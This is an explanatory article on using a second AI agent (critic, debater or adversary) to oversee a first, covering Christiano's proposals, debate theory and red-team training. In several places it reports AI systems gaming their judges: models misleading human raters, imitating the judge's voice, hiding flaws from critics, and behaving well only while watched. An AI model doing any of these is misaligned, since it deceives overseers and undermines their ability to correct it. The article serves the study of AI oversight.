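# Using a second AI agent to find and correct the errors of a first

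## Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

People can use a second AI agent to find and correct the errors of a first when they cannot fully check the first agent's work themselves. The overseer, the person or organisation responsible for the first agent, has the second agent look for failures, judges what it finds, and trains the first agent on the result. The second agent may be a critic, which examines an answer or a plan and argues that it is flawed or sound, or an adversary, which searches for inputs that make the first agent behave badly.

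The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their overseers intend. The idea's founding texts are blog posts by the researcher Paul Christiano from the 2010s. One of them, also available on the website Arbital, is titled *Adversarial collaboration*. In science, that phrase refers to a different practice, in which rival researchers design a joint study to settle a disagreement.

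### Models, training and reward

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. The behaviour of most models today depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by hand. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as a technique that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The reward is a number, and after each batch of attempts the training procedure shifts the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

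Much then depends on where the number comes from, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares the main sources. Human feedback comes from people who rate outputs or, more often, from a second model trained to imitate their ratings, because people are too slow and expensive to rate everything. AI feedback comes from a model that judges the output. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Each is a stand-in for what the overseer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well on the stand-in while doing worse at the real task.

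### A chip layout and the design of an AI

In his post, Christiano imagines an employer whose employees, who stand for AI systems, are all much smarter than the employer. For some work this is not a problem. If the employer wants a good layout for the components of a computer chip and can easily measure how good a layout is, the employer only needs to collect proposals, test them and pay according to the results, without understanding why the best layout is best.

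Google has since automated almost exactly this job. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to place the large components of a chip on a grid, one at a time. The model received a single score after placing the last component, and the score was lower for longer or more crowded wiring. The score was approximate because the commercial software that measures a layout properly can take many hours for one design, sometimes over a day, and reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. The researchers instead estimated wire length from the size of the rectangle that encloses each group of connected parts, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. Anyone who suspected that the model had learned to score well on the approximation without producing good layouts could still check by running the slow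 software. In under six hours, the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, while the best alternatives took weeks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that three generations of Google's AI chips used it.

Suppose the employer wants the design of an AI that is smarter than anyone involved and will act on its own in the world. The employer can build whatever the employees propose and test it in many environments. Christiano objects that such tests cannot reward the right thing. One AI might share the employer's values, while another might share the values of the employees, who want to get paid. The second AI therefore has a reason to do well on every test, which includes appearing to share the employer's values while the employer is watching. Both AIs get full marks and earn the employees the same reward, and the employer finds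 out which one it has only when it stops watching.

This argument assumes that the AI can tell when someone is watching, or at least that it behaves well whenever it is unsure. If the second AI mistook a test for real use, it might misbehave and be caught, and staging such tests is a large part of an adversary's work. The argument still shows that good results on ordinary tests are much weaker evidence about an AI than about a chip, because a chip's layout does not behave differently when someone measures it.

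The employer could instead refuse to build anything it does not understand, and reward only proposals that it can follow and that look clearly good. This has some merit, since people often recognise good ideas that they could not have had. But it shifts the employees' effort towards convincing the employer, and a convincing proposal need not be a good one. Write the apparent quality of a proposal as *a* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is its real quality and *e* is the employer's error in judging it. Rewarding a high *a* rewards *q* and *e* alike, so if the employees find it easier to raise *e*, the reward encourages them to bury a weakness or write with more assurance. Christiano expects the problem to grow as the ideas become more complicated, because subtle faults become more likely. The employer might respond with extreme caution, but checking a proposal that carefully could be harder than coming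 up with the idea in the first place.

### Experiments in rewarding approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human evaluators. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 on the programs, but it barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. With one of the two rewards for question answering, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model trained with that reward learned to pick out or invent supporting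 evidence. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests its evaluators tended to try.

The evaluators struggled partly because they were short of time, since other people working without a time limit had already established the right answers to the questions. The programming reward is also open to criticism because it depended only on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which could easily encourage code that passes easy tests and little else. The researchers chose it because their evaluators checked programs in much the same way, and its correlation with human ratings (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between different people's ratings (0.63).

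With a model as the judge, the drift can go further. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Google model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to monitor the training. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The same model reached 77% when a program checked its answers.

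The model had started to write commentary into its solutions in the voice of the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. It also took on an authoritative tone and declared some problems faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An overseer without the answers would have seen only a rising reward and could not have known when to stop training.

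### Outputs that are hard to judge, and failures that are rare

In both experiments the judge saw the bad output and misjudged it. Supervision can also fail when anybody would recognise the output as bad but nobody sees it in time. Christiano, in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, treats these as the two big drivers of risk from AI. One danger is a system so capable that people cannot tell it has done something terrible until it is too late, for example until they have carried out its plan. The other is a system that behaves well throughout training and turns on people once it is in use, or once it is too capable for them to correct.

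Judging a system's outputs is not especially hard when the system is less capable than its overseer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* illustrates this with transcripts, records of what a system observed and did in one episode. If a person can read the transcript and see whether something is wrong, the overseer has a reliable judgment to use in fixing the fault. With a more capable system, the fault may be too subtle to catch. The interviewer in the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* gives the example of Amazon hiring a robot as its chief executive and trying to reward it for decisions that serve the company's long-run profit. Amazon cannot make those decisions as well as the robot can, and it cannot be sure which of the robot's decisions were good.

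Rare failures remain a problem even if every verdict is right. Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at the research organisation Redwood Research, points out in the same interview that good verdicts may be too expensive to obtain for everything a system does once it is in use. The system itself then has to get things right nearly every time. Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it cannot correct failures that never occur during training. If a system fails disastrously in one episode out of a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 training episodes will contain no such failure. In a hundred million episodes of use, the overseer should expect about a hundred disasters.

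Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* defines the distinction more precisely. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. The overseer can then keep collecting data on what the system does and retraining it, so that bad behaviour changes before it adds up to anything irreversible. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and *T* the number of decisions. The aim is a system whose total performance falls short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the maximum shortfall per decision shrinks as *T* increases. If ρ, *k* and the constant all equal 1, it is 0.01 after ten thousand decisions and 0.001 after a million.

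If one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as all that is at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. The standard proof of such bounds also does not cover neural networks, the kind of model in general use, and Christiano argues only informally that they should behave similarly. The definition is still useful because it sets disasters aside while leaving the difficulty of judging outputs mostly intact. In Christiano's account, even a low-stakes world can deteriorate badly, one small piece at a time, if people do not understand what its AI systems are doing.

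A critic helps a judge assess outputs that the judge cannot assess unaided, by pointing out what is wrong with them. An adversary looks for inputs that cause rare failures before the system meets those inputs in use. The overseer can then use the failures it finds for adversarial training, which means training the system on them, usually over several rounds. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide Google DeepMind's plans in a similar way. "Amplified oversight" covers methods for getting better verdicts on what a system does, and "robust training" covers where the system needs those verdicts to behave well reliably.

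The suspicious episodes an adversary finds are of little use unless a critic, or some other reliable judge, can tell which are failures. Christiano acknowledges that recognising a disaster in simulation presupposes a solution to the problem of judging what the system did. A system that hides its aims makes failures harder both to find and to judge. Ziegler regards this mainly as a problem of high stakes, because a system can behave perfectly under a perfect training signal and fail afterwards, but a poor signal also lets it fool the overseer from the start.

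### Two terms from game theory

A critic or an adversary gains by exposing the system's faults, and the system gains by giving it nothing to expose, so researchers often describe the arrangement as a game. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. When Kenton and colleagues add a critic to their mathematics task, the model that writes a solution receives a reward *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*. These rewards add up to one, but the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting a half from each reward makes the total zero without changing how either player should act.

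A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the first player's payoff when it uses strategy *s* and the second player uses *t*. In a zero-sum game the second player's payoff is −*u*(*s*, *t*), so a pair (*s*\*, *t*\*) is an equilibrium if *u*(*s*, *t*\*) ≤ *u*(*s*\*, *t*\*) ≤ *u*(*s*\*, *t*) for every alternative *s* and *t*. In matching pennies, the usual small example, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match and the second wins otherwise. A player who always shows heads will lose to an opponent who has noticed. If both toss the coin to decide, each breaks even on average and neither can do better by switching alone, so tossing is the equilibrium.

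## A proposer, a critic and a judge

If an employer pays for plans that look good, employees will produce plans that look better than they are. To address this, Christiano's *Adversarial collaboration* proposes hiring two teams. Team A, the proposer, tries to come up with an idea that the employer will think is good. Team B, the critic, tries to convince the employer that it isn't. The employer is the judge and decides which team to believe. Christiano credits parts of the scheme to discussions with the researcher Katja Grace.

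The copy of the post on Arbital has no date, but the post very probably dates from 2 February 2016 or earlier. Christiano's index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists it, and he last edited another copy of that index, on the AI Alignment Forum, on that day.

A critic can help even when the employer has a clear measure of performance. With the chip layouts, team B might point out that a layout scores well only because of how the software estimates wire length, or that it has a side effect nobody thought to measure.

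### Rules for the critic

Christiano wants team B, the critic, to be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to think. How much longer depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with accepting a bad idea. An employer can accept a mediocre chip layout, but should give the critic plenty of time before switching on an autonomous AI. Christiano hopes a strong critic will do little damage to good plans, because a good enough idea will look good however clever the critic is.

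Team B should also know everything that team A knows and overhear as much of its thinking as possible, which would make it very hard for team A to mislead anyone on purpose. Human teams can do this only up to a point, but two AI systems might literally share a mental state. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest giving each agent the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". The judge cannot read activations, so a critic may know that a plan contains a trap and still be unable to show it to the judge.

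Irving and colleagues set a weaker requirement on the agents' relative strength than the earlier post did. They want the two agents to be about equally capable, since a much stronger proposer could tell lies that the critic cannot refute. To achieve this, they would have one model play both sides.

The opposite worry is that a clever critic can find something wrong with almost anything. Suppose team A proposes a way to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system over one weekend, and team B replies that a different supplier would be slightly cheaper. Even if that is true, rejecting every plan that somebody can improve would leave the hospital with no plan. Christiano therefore requires team B to find significant flaws, such as the hospital being unable to go back to the old system if the transfer failed.

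Team A can then reply, over several rounds if necessary. It can explain that the plan already keeps the old system running for a month, or add that step.

Team B may also try tricks. It might insist that the plan has a terrible fault too subtle to explain, make desperate emotional appeals, or threaten the person who has to carry the plan out. The employer may not dare to go ahead after such a warning, but rewarding it would encourage more of the same. Christiano's solution is to call some outcomes a tie, in which the employer drops the plan and team B earns nothing. The drawback is that some faults really are too subtle to explain, and team B has no reason to spend time on them.

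Irving and colleagues have a related rule for questions that are too hard to settle. The judge should reward an agent for admitting ignorance only if the agent can defend the claim that its ignorance is justified, and the other agent may attack this claim like any other. If the judge accepted such admissions too readily, the agents would never answer anything.

The rewards also have to be large enough for both teams to care much more about winning than about whether the employer uses the plan. Otherwise team B might hold back criticism of a plan it wanted the employer to use, and team A, expecting this, might propose such a plan.

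For a similar reason, Christiano would bring in a new team A after each rejection, so that no team can earn more by having its first plan rejected. A team allowed to return might deliberately propose a poor plan first to make its second look sensible. This rule is a little hard to reconcile with the rebuttals, in which team A may change its plan, since a large enough change amounts to a second plan. The employer would have to decide how much team A may change a plan before it counts as rejected.

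### How many bad plans survive

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 plans are bad, and that the critic exposes 90% of the bad plans but also gets 10% of the good ones wrongly rejected. Then 30 bad plans and 630 good ones remain, so about 4.5% of the remaining plans are bad, compared with 30% if the employer had accepted everything. If the critic exposes only half of the bad plans, 150 of them remain alongside the same 630 good ones, and the share rises to about 19%.

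In general, let *p* be the share of plans that are bad, *d* the share of bad plans that the critic exposes, and *f* the share of good plans that it wrongly sinks. The share of surviving plans that are bad is then

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *d* equals *f*, this comes to *p*, and the employer would do just as well to reject plans at random. If the critic still exposed 90% of the bad plans but its false objections led the employer to reject half of the good ones, the employer would lose 350 good plans, and the bad share of the survivors would rise from 4.5% to about 8%.

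The weak point in the calculation is *d*, because it depends on what team A is trying to do. Christiano describes two extreme ways to set team A's goal. In one, the employer rewards team A for a plan that sounds good, whatever team B later says about it. Team A then has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, so the employer may have to consider many good-sounding plans that team B shows to be flawed. In the other, the employer rewards team A only if the plan survives team B's scrutiny. That should save a lot of time, since team A will look for the flaws itself before team B does.

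But team A can also get bad plans through by writing ones whose flaws team B cannot explain to the employer. Suppose the 30 bad plans that got through were all of this kind, and that such plans always get through. Each earns team A the same reward as a good plan that survives, while each of the 270 exposed plans earns nothing. Team A will stop writing plans like those 270, but whether the employer gets better plans depends on whether team A replaces them with good plans or with more plans like the 30.

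| What replaces the 270 exposed plans | Survivors out of 1,000 | Bad share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 903 | 3% |
| Half good plans, half plans with flaws that team B cannot explain | about 917 | 18% |
| Plans with flaws that team B cannot explain | 930 | 32% |

In the middle case, only 16.5% of team A's plans are now bad, down from 30%. The employer is still worse off, because the plans that get past the critic are four times as likely to be bad as before. The employer would also have trouble noticing, because in all three cases about nine in ten plans get past the critic, which appears to have little left to do. Which case comes about depends on whether team A finds it easier to write a good plan or to hide a flaw. The programming model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had no critic to get past, but it learned to write code that was harder to read.

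This is why Christiano prefers to reward team A for plans that merely sound good, if the employer can tolerate the rejections. The employer can feel fairly comfortable when team B finds no holes in a plan that team A didn't design to get past it. Christiano says the employer should be "(slightly)" less comfortable when team A did design the plan that way, but the table suggests that the drop could be much larger.

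The employer could also repeat the first option several times, learning from each rejection what a hidden flaw looks like. Team A would then have to sound good to a better-informed employer. Christiano expects this approach to eventually have the same problem, because team A's plans would come to fit whatever the employer has learned to check.

### A third team

To get some of the benefits of both options, Christiano adds a team C that is better equipped than the other two. The employer could use it in one of two ways.

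Team C could look for flaws in the plans that survive team B. Team A would be rewarded for getting a plan past team B and would keep that reward even if team C overturned the plan, so it would gain nothing by learning to fool team C. If team C exposed 90% of the 30 bad survivors in the original example and wrongly rejected 10% of the 630 good ones, 3 of the remaining 570 plans would be bad, about 0.5%. That estimate is optimistic, because the 30 bad plans have already got past one critic and will be harder than average for a second to catch. The benefit would also be lost if the employer used team C's verdicts to decide which version of team A to keep, since team A's success would then depend on team C.

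Alternatively, team C could coach the employer on what to watch out for before team A speaks. Team A tries only to sound plausible, and team C is penalized if the employer accepts a plan that team B later overturns. The employer should then reject more of the bad plans without help, and team A would have no added reason to design plans against team B. But team C could avoid the penalty, as Christiano states it, by teaching the employer to reject everything, so it would also need some reward when the employer accepts a good plan.

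Christiano lists several other measures an employer could combine with the critic. The employer could ask the employees how to get better information out of smart employees, although somebody has to judge that advice too. The employer could also work with employees who are only just smart enough for the job, or limit team A to the kinds of proposal that people understand best.

The employer could also ask for proposals that are designed to be easier to verify. Some ideas can fail in subtle ways, while others can easily be shown to be bad if they are. A hospital plan that ended by automatically comparing every old record with its new copy would be closer to the second kind, because the comparison would reveal a botched transfer immediately. Finally, the employer could withhold the reward until it had seen how the idea worked in practice, and have team B help design the tests. This would work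 better for patient records than for the design of an autonomous AI, which might behave well only while it was being tested. Christiano does not regard any of these measures as a complete solution.

### From one objection to many

Irving and colleagues turned the contest into a game with exact rules. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and nobody assigns the agents sides, so both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues intend the game mainly as a way to train the agents. After training, the overseer can take an agent's answer without holding a debate.

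In their example, a traveller asks where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first agent then switched to Hawaii, it would lose, even if Hawaii were the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule is stricter than Christiano's earlier one, which let team A fix its plan. It keeps the debate short because the agents follow a single line of argument instead of covering every possible argument about every destination.

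To see how much a judge could settle in this way, the researchers used complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Theorists consider such programs efficient. The researchers gave the agents unlimited computing power.

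Without help, the judge can answer the questions in the class P, which are those that an efficient program can answer. If a single agent may offer evidence, the judge can also answer the questions in the class NP, for which every "yes" has evidence short enough for the judge to check, however hard it was to find. One example is whether a salesman can visit 50 cities in under 5,000 kilometres, because anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route.

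Now let a critic make one objection. A good example is whether some smaller circuit can do the same job as a given one. The proposer shows the judge a smaller circuit, but the judge cannot test it on every input. With 100 input wires that can each be on or off, there are about 10^30 combinations. The critic only has to name one combination on which the two circuits give different results, and the judge can run both to see whether it is right. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P. They ask whether there is a plan to which no objection is valid, or in symbols whether

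∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question, *x* the plan, *y* the objection, and *H* the judge, which outputs 1 if the plan withstands the objection. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every".

An objection may have an answer, and the answer may have a flaw, so a debate may need more moves. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the class of questions the judge can decide is at least as large as before. If the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions about perfect play in any game of limited length, and about the state of a simulated system after an exponential number of steps. The mathematics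 is older than its application to AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers convincing an efficient judge to the alternating Turing machines of Chandra and colleagues.

Irving and colleagues show how this works by counting primes. A small version uses the numbers below 16, which include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven. The judge asks for separate counts for 0 to 7 and for 8 to 15, which must add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of the proposer's counts must be false. If it gives four and three, the critic picks the upper half, and the proposer has to split that too. It might claim one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. The critic picks the false count again. After two more splits, the proposer is left claiming that a single non-prime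 number, perhaps 15, is prime, and the judge can check that directly.

For the numbers below 2^100, the same procedure takes 100 splits. The judge does 100 additions and tests one number out of about 10^30. If the proposer gives the true total at the start, it can answer every challenge truthfully, so the critic cannot win.

The judge does not need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits a judge has to inspect to decide correctly. For a question that a circuit of size *s* can answer, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million components. They also found that, for inputs of length *n*, the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information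 for each input length. These results cover only how much the judge must read, and a human judge may still find a few bits hard to interpret without the rest of the debate.

### What optimal play assumes

All of these results assume optimal play, in which each agent always makes the best move available to it. An optimal critic never misses a winning objection to a flawed plan, and the judge is a fixed program that cannot be persuaded to accept an invalid objection. In terms of the earlier figures, the critic therefore exposes 100% of the bad plans and causes none of the good ones to be rejected.

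In long debates, small departures from this standard can add up. In the prime-counting game, a proposer with a false total can make only one half false at each split. If the critic picks the wrong half even once, the proposer can tell the truth from then on and win. A critic that picked correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would have a 96% chance of making no mistakes over the four splits of the small example, but only a 37% chance over 100 splits.

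Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and they call the comparison an analogy. They base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say researchers have to test in each setting. They also acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that agents which come close will still try to be honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

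A human is also a less dependable judge than a program. The researchers imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic must name the first faulty step, which stops it from moving to a new complaint whenever the proposer answers the last one. The two agents then argue until they disagree only about one small inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. The researchers expect readers to be uneasy about this method, and they leave the question of whether people can judge this way to experiments.

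Some plans are also harder to divide than a count. The numbers of primes in two halves add up to the total, but it is much less clear how to break a judgment that rests on several kinds of weak evidence into parts that a critic can attack one at a time. Randomness causes a different problem. Two agents can settle a dispute about a simulation by asking for its state halfway through, picking the half that contains the error, and repeating this until they disagree about a single step. But if every step involves some randomness, a dishonest proposer can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible and the final result is extremely unlikely, which leaves the critic with no single step to point to. Fixing the random choices in advance would solve this in theory, but the researchers doubt that real agents could learn to play that version, especially when small changes have large effects.

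The assumption that the agents have unlimited computing power is the hardest to carry over to real AI systems, because a critic with limited power may know that there is an error but be unable to locate it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes two later protocols that try to avoid this assumption. Doubly-efficient debate, from 2024, works for agents with limited computing power, but on a narrower class of problems. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate (2025)* covers a broader class of problems that agents can break down into smaller and smaller parts. It allows a computation to consult human judgment as it runs, but aims to do so rarely. Its main targets are questions whose answer is "yes" exactly when there is a proof that a machine could check within a set time, if the machine could ask for human judgments along the way.

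## An adversary that searches for inputs on which a system fails

An overseer needs an adversary to find failures that have not happened yet, such as a self-driving car's failure on a street it has never seen, because a critic cannot help with these. In two posts published on 28 May 2016, Christiano described how an adversary could search for such failures. *Learning with catastrophes* defines the problem and gives a procedure for solving it. *Red teams* gives more detail on the step in which a second AI agent does the searching.

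### Episodes, transcripts and a judge

Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In his model, the system works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript τ and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. For the car, an episode might be one trip. The transcript would contain the camera images and the movements of the wheel and pedals, and the reward might be higher for a quicker trip.

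During training, the overseer can ask a judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. The judge can rule on invented transcripts as well as real ones, so this part of the training can begin before the car has driven at all. Once in use, the system has to act without the judge, because nobody has time to review each steering decision. If it produces even one catastrophic transcript in real use, it has failed, regardless of how much reward it had earned. Two numbers therefore describe its performance: the probability that it fails catastrophically, and the total reward it earns if it does not.

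In a comment on the post, avturchin suggested giving the system a fast imitation of the judge that it could consult while in use. But the imitation would also be a trained model, and it would have to be right about the same rare cases that ordinary training misses.

The model also assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does, given what it has observed so far. The aim is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. That policy may do less well than a reckless one, just as a car that always slows down at blind corners arrives a little later than one that doesn't.

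Christiano set up the problem this way because machine learning usually cannot rule out catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions, for example that the situations a system meets in use resemble those in its training. A judge who can assess invented situations allows much weaker assumptions.

### What the judge must be able to decide

The judge should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the system to handle them. If a lorry pushes a waiting car into a pedestrian, the transcript doesn't count as catastrophic, because the car did not make a bad decision. Accelerating while the car's cameras switch to a different street fifty times a second is a bad decision, but it doesn't count either, because no real street looks like that.

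Without conditions of this kind, the assumption that a safe policy exists would be false. Rohin Shah (2019) explains why in *Alignment Newsletter #43*. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer program can do, and the judge looks only at the outcome. Then for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter what the system does, so every policy fails there and no training can help. The overseer must either limit what the environment can do or have the judge consider the system's actions as well as the outcome.

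In the comments on the post, the reader rmoehn objected that Christiano's two conditions already cover this. Shah replied that they change what the procedure can guarantee. A judge of actions must ask whether the system could have known they would lead to something bad. Training on those verdicts prevents only the catastrophes the system could have foreseen, while the post seems to guarantee that none will happen. Shah thought the post should have stated this requirement on the judge explicitly. The reader agreed, and had already noted that a system held responsible for every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing disasters and neglect its main task.

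This makes the judge's work harder. Anyone can see that a car has hit a pedestrian, but deciding whether it should have slowed down takes some knowledge of driving and of what the cameras showed. A human judge may see nothing wrong with a catastrophic action by a powerful system. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

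Shah also wondered whether catastrophes need separate treatment. A corrigible system, one that accepts correction and does not work against the people in charge of it, might know enough to avoid disasters even if it were not very capable. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that a system could appear corrigible in training but not be corrigible in use, so an overseer might have to train it against catastrophes to make it corrigible, and Shah accepted this.

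### Hardening a system

Christiano's procedure "hardens" the system before each real episode:

1. Run the system in every possible environment, and have the judge examine each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the system's training data with a reward of −1, retrain the system, and go back to step 1.
3. If the search finds no catastrophic transcript, let the real episode begin.

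A reward of −1 is lower than any the system can get in an ordinary episode, so it scores higher by achieving nothing than by causing a catastrophe.

Even if repairing one failure can cause another, the process must end provided that the system chooses from a finite set *H* of candidate policies, each policy always acts the same way on the same observations, and at least one of them never fails. The system follows any candidate that has not yet been ruled out. Each failure the search finds rules out every candidate that would have acted the same way, including the one the system was following. A policy that never fails is never ruled out, because it would have acted differently. The search can therefore find at most |*H*| − 1 failures. Since the search covers every environment, once it finds no more failures, the policy the system is following cannot fail in any of them.

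*Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, proves the same bound for a learner that predicts labels. Christiano's own bound does not need a finite list of policies. He assumes a competent learner and limits the number of failures to the sum of the number of episodes and the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for writing programs automatically, uses almost the same loop. The computer proposes a program, a checker looks for an input on which the program fails, and the next proposal must also handle that input. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains in the same way why the loop must end when there are finitely many candidates. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) points out that the loop may never end when there are infinitely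 many candidates.

A dam illustrates the infinite case. Suppose the system must open the gates when the water rises above an exact threshold, and a mistake in either direction is catastrophic. However many failures the system has learned from, a gap remains between the highest level known to require closed gates and the lowest known to require open ones. An adversary can always test the level halfway between them, and whatever the system does there, some threshold within the gap would make it wrong. Sutherland and Hu use this argument to show that a learner can go on making mistakes indefinitely, even when it only has to learn a single number.

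### An example with 1,024 policies

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate policies, at least one of which never fails, and every decision is yes or no. A system that follows one surviving candidate at a time may fail up to 1,023 times before the adversary can find no more inputs on which it fails.

The system can do much better by letting all the surviving candidates vote on each decision. If the majority's answer is catastrophic, the system discards every candidate that voted for it, which is at least half of them. At most 512 candidates are left after one failure, 256 after two, and one after ten, so the system can fail at most ten times. In general the limit is log₂|*H*|.

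How much the vote helps depends on what the policies have in common. Suppose a plant has 1,024 valves, and in an emergency the system must open one particular valve and keep the rest shut. Any mistake is a disaster. Each candidate policy opens a different valve. If the system follows one policy and opens the wrong valve, it rules out only that policy, so 1,023 remain. With bad luck it will go through nearly all of them. A system that takes a vote keeps every valve shut, because for each valve all but one of the policies would keep it shut. It fails only at the valve it should have opened, and from that failure it learns which policy is right.

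The number of failures a system needs to see also depends on which ones the adversary reports. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies this in a model that Angluin introduced in 1988, in which a learner proposes a rule and the environment either accepts it or returns a counterexample. A wrong policy in the plant fails in two places, because it opens the wrong valve and leaves the right one shut. An adversary that always reports the wrongly opened valve can force 1,023 failures. One that picks between the two at random reveals the right valve half the time, so the system needs only about two failures on average.

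None of these numbers carries over directly to a modern AI model. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. A majority vote among them would fail at most 16 billion times, but computing that vote is infeasible in practice. Ordinary training also makes the behaviour it penalises less likely rather than strictly ruling anything out, so the argument still has to assume a competent learner.

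### What random testing can establish

Christiano calls the exhaustive search the big problem with the procedure. If an episode has 50 steps, and the system can observe any of ten things at each one, there are 10^50 possible sequences of observations. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 3 × 10^33 years to try them all, and each further step would multiply that time by ten.

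Testing the system on a random sample of the situations it will meet in use takes much less effort. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the system fails each test with probability *p*, it passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Drug regulators require the same calculation for a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

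At 95% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in a thousand, and a bound of one in a million takes three million tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident in the car, and 300 million to reach 95% confidence. If the engineers then changed the software, they would have to start the tests again.

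The same problem affects language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. A model that passes all 1,000 queries in a test could still have a failure rate of almost 0.3%, which would mean nearly three million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

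Developers can learn more from each test if they record the chance of a harmful answer as well as whether the system passed or failed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measured these chances for queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. They found that the highest chance in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, and used this to predict the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

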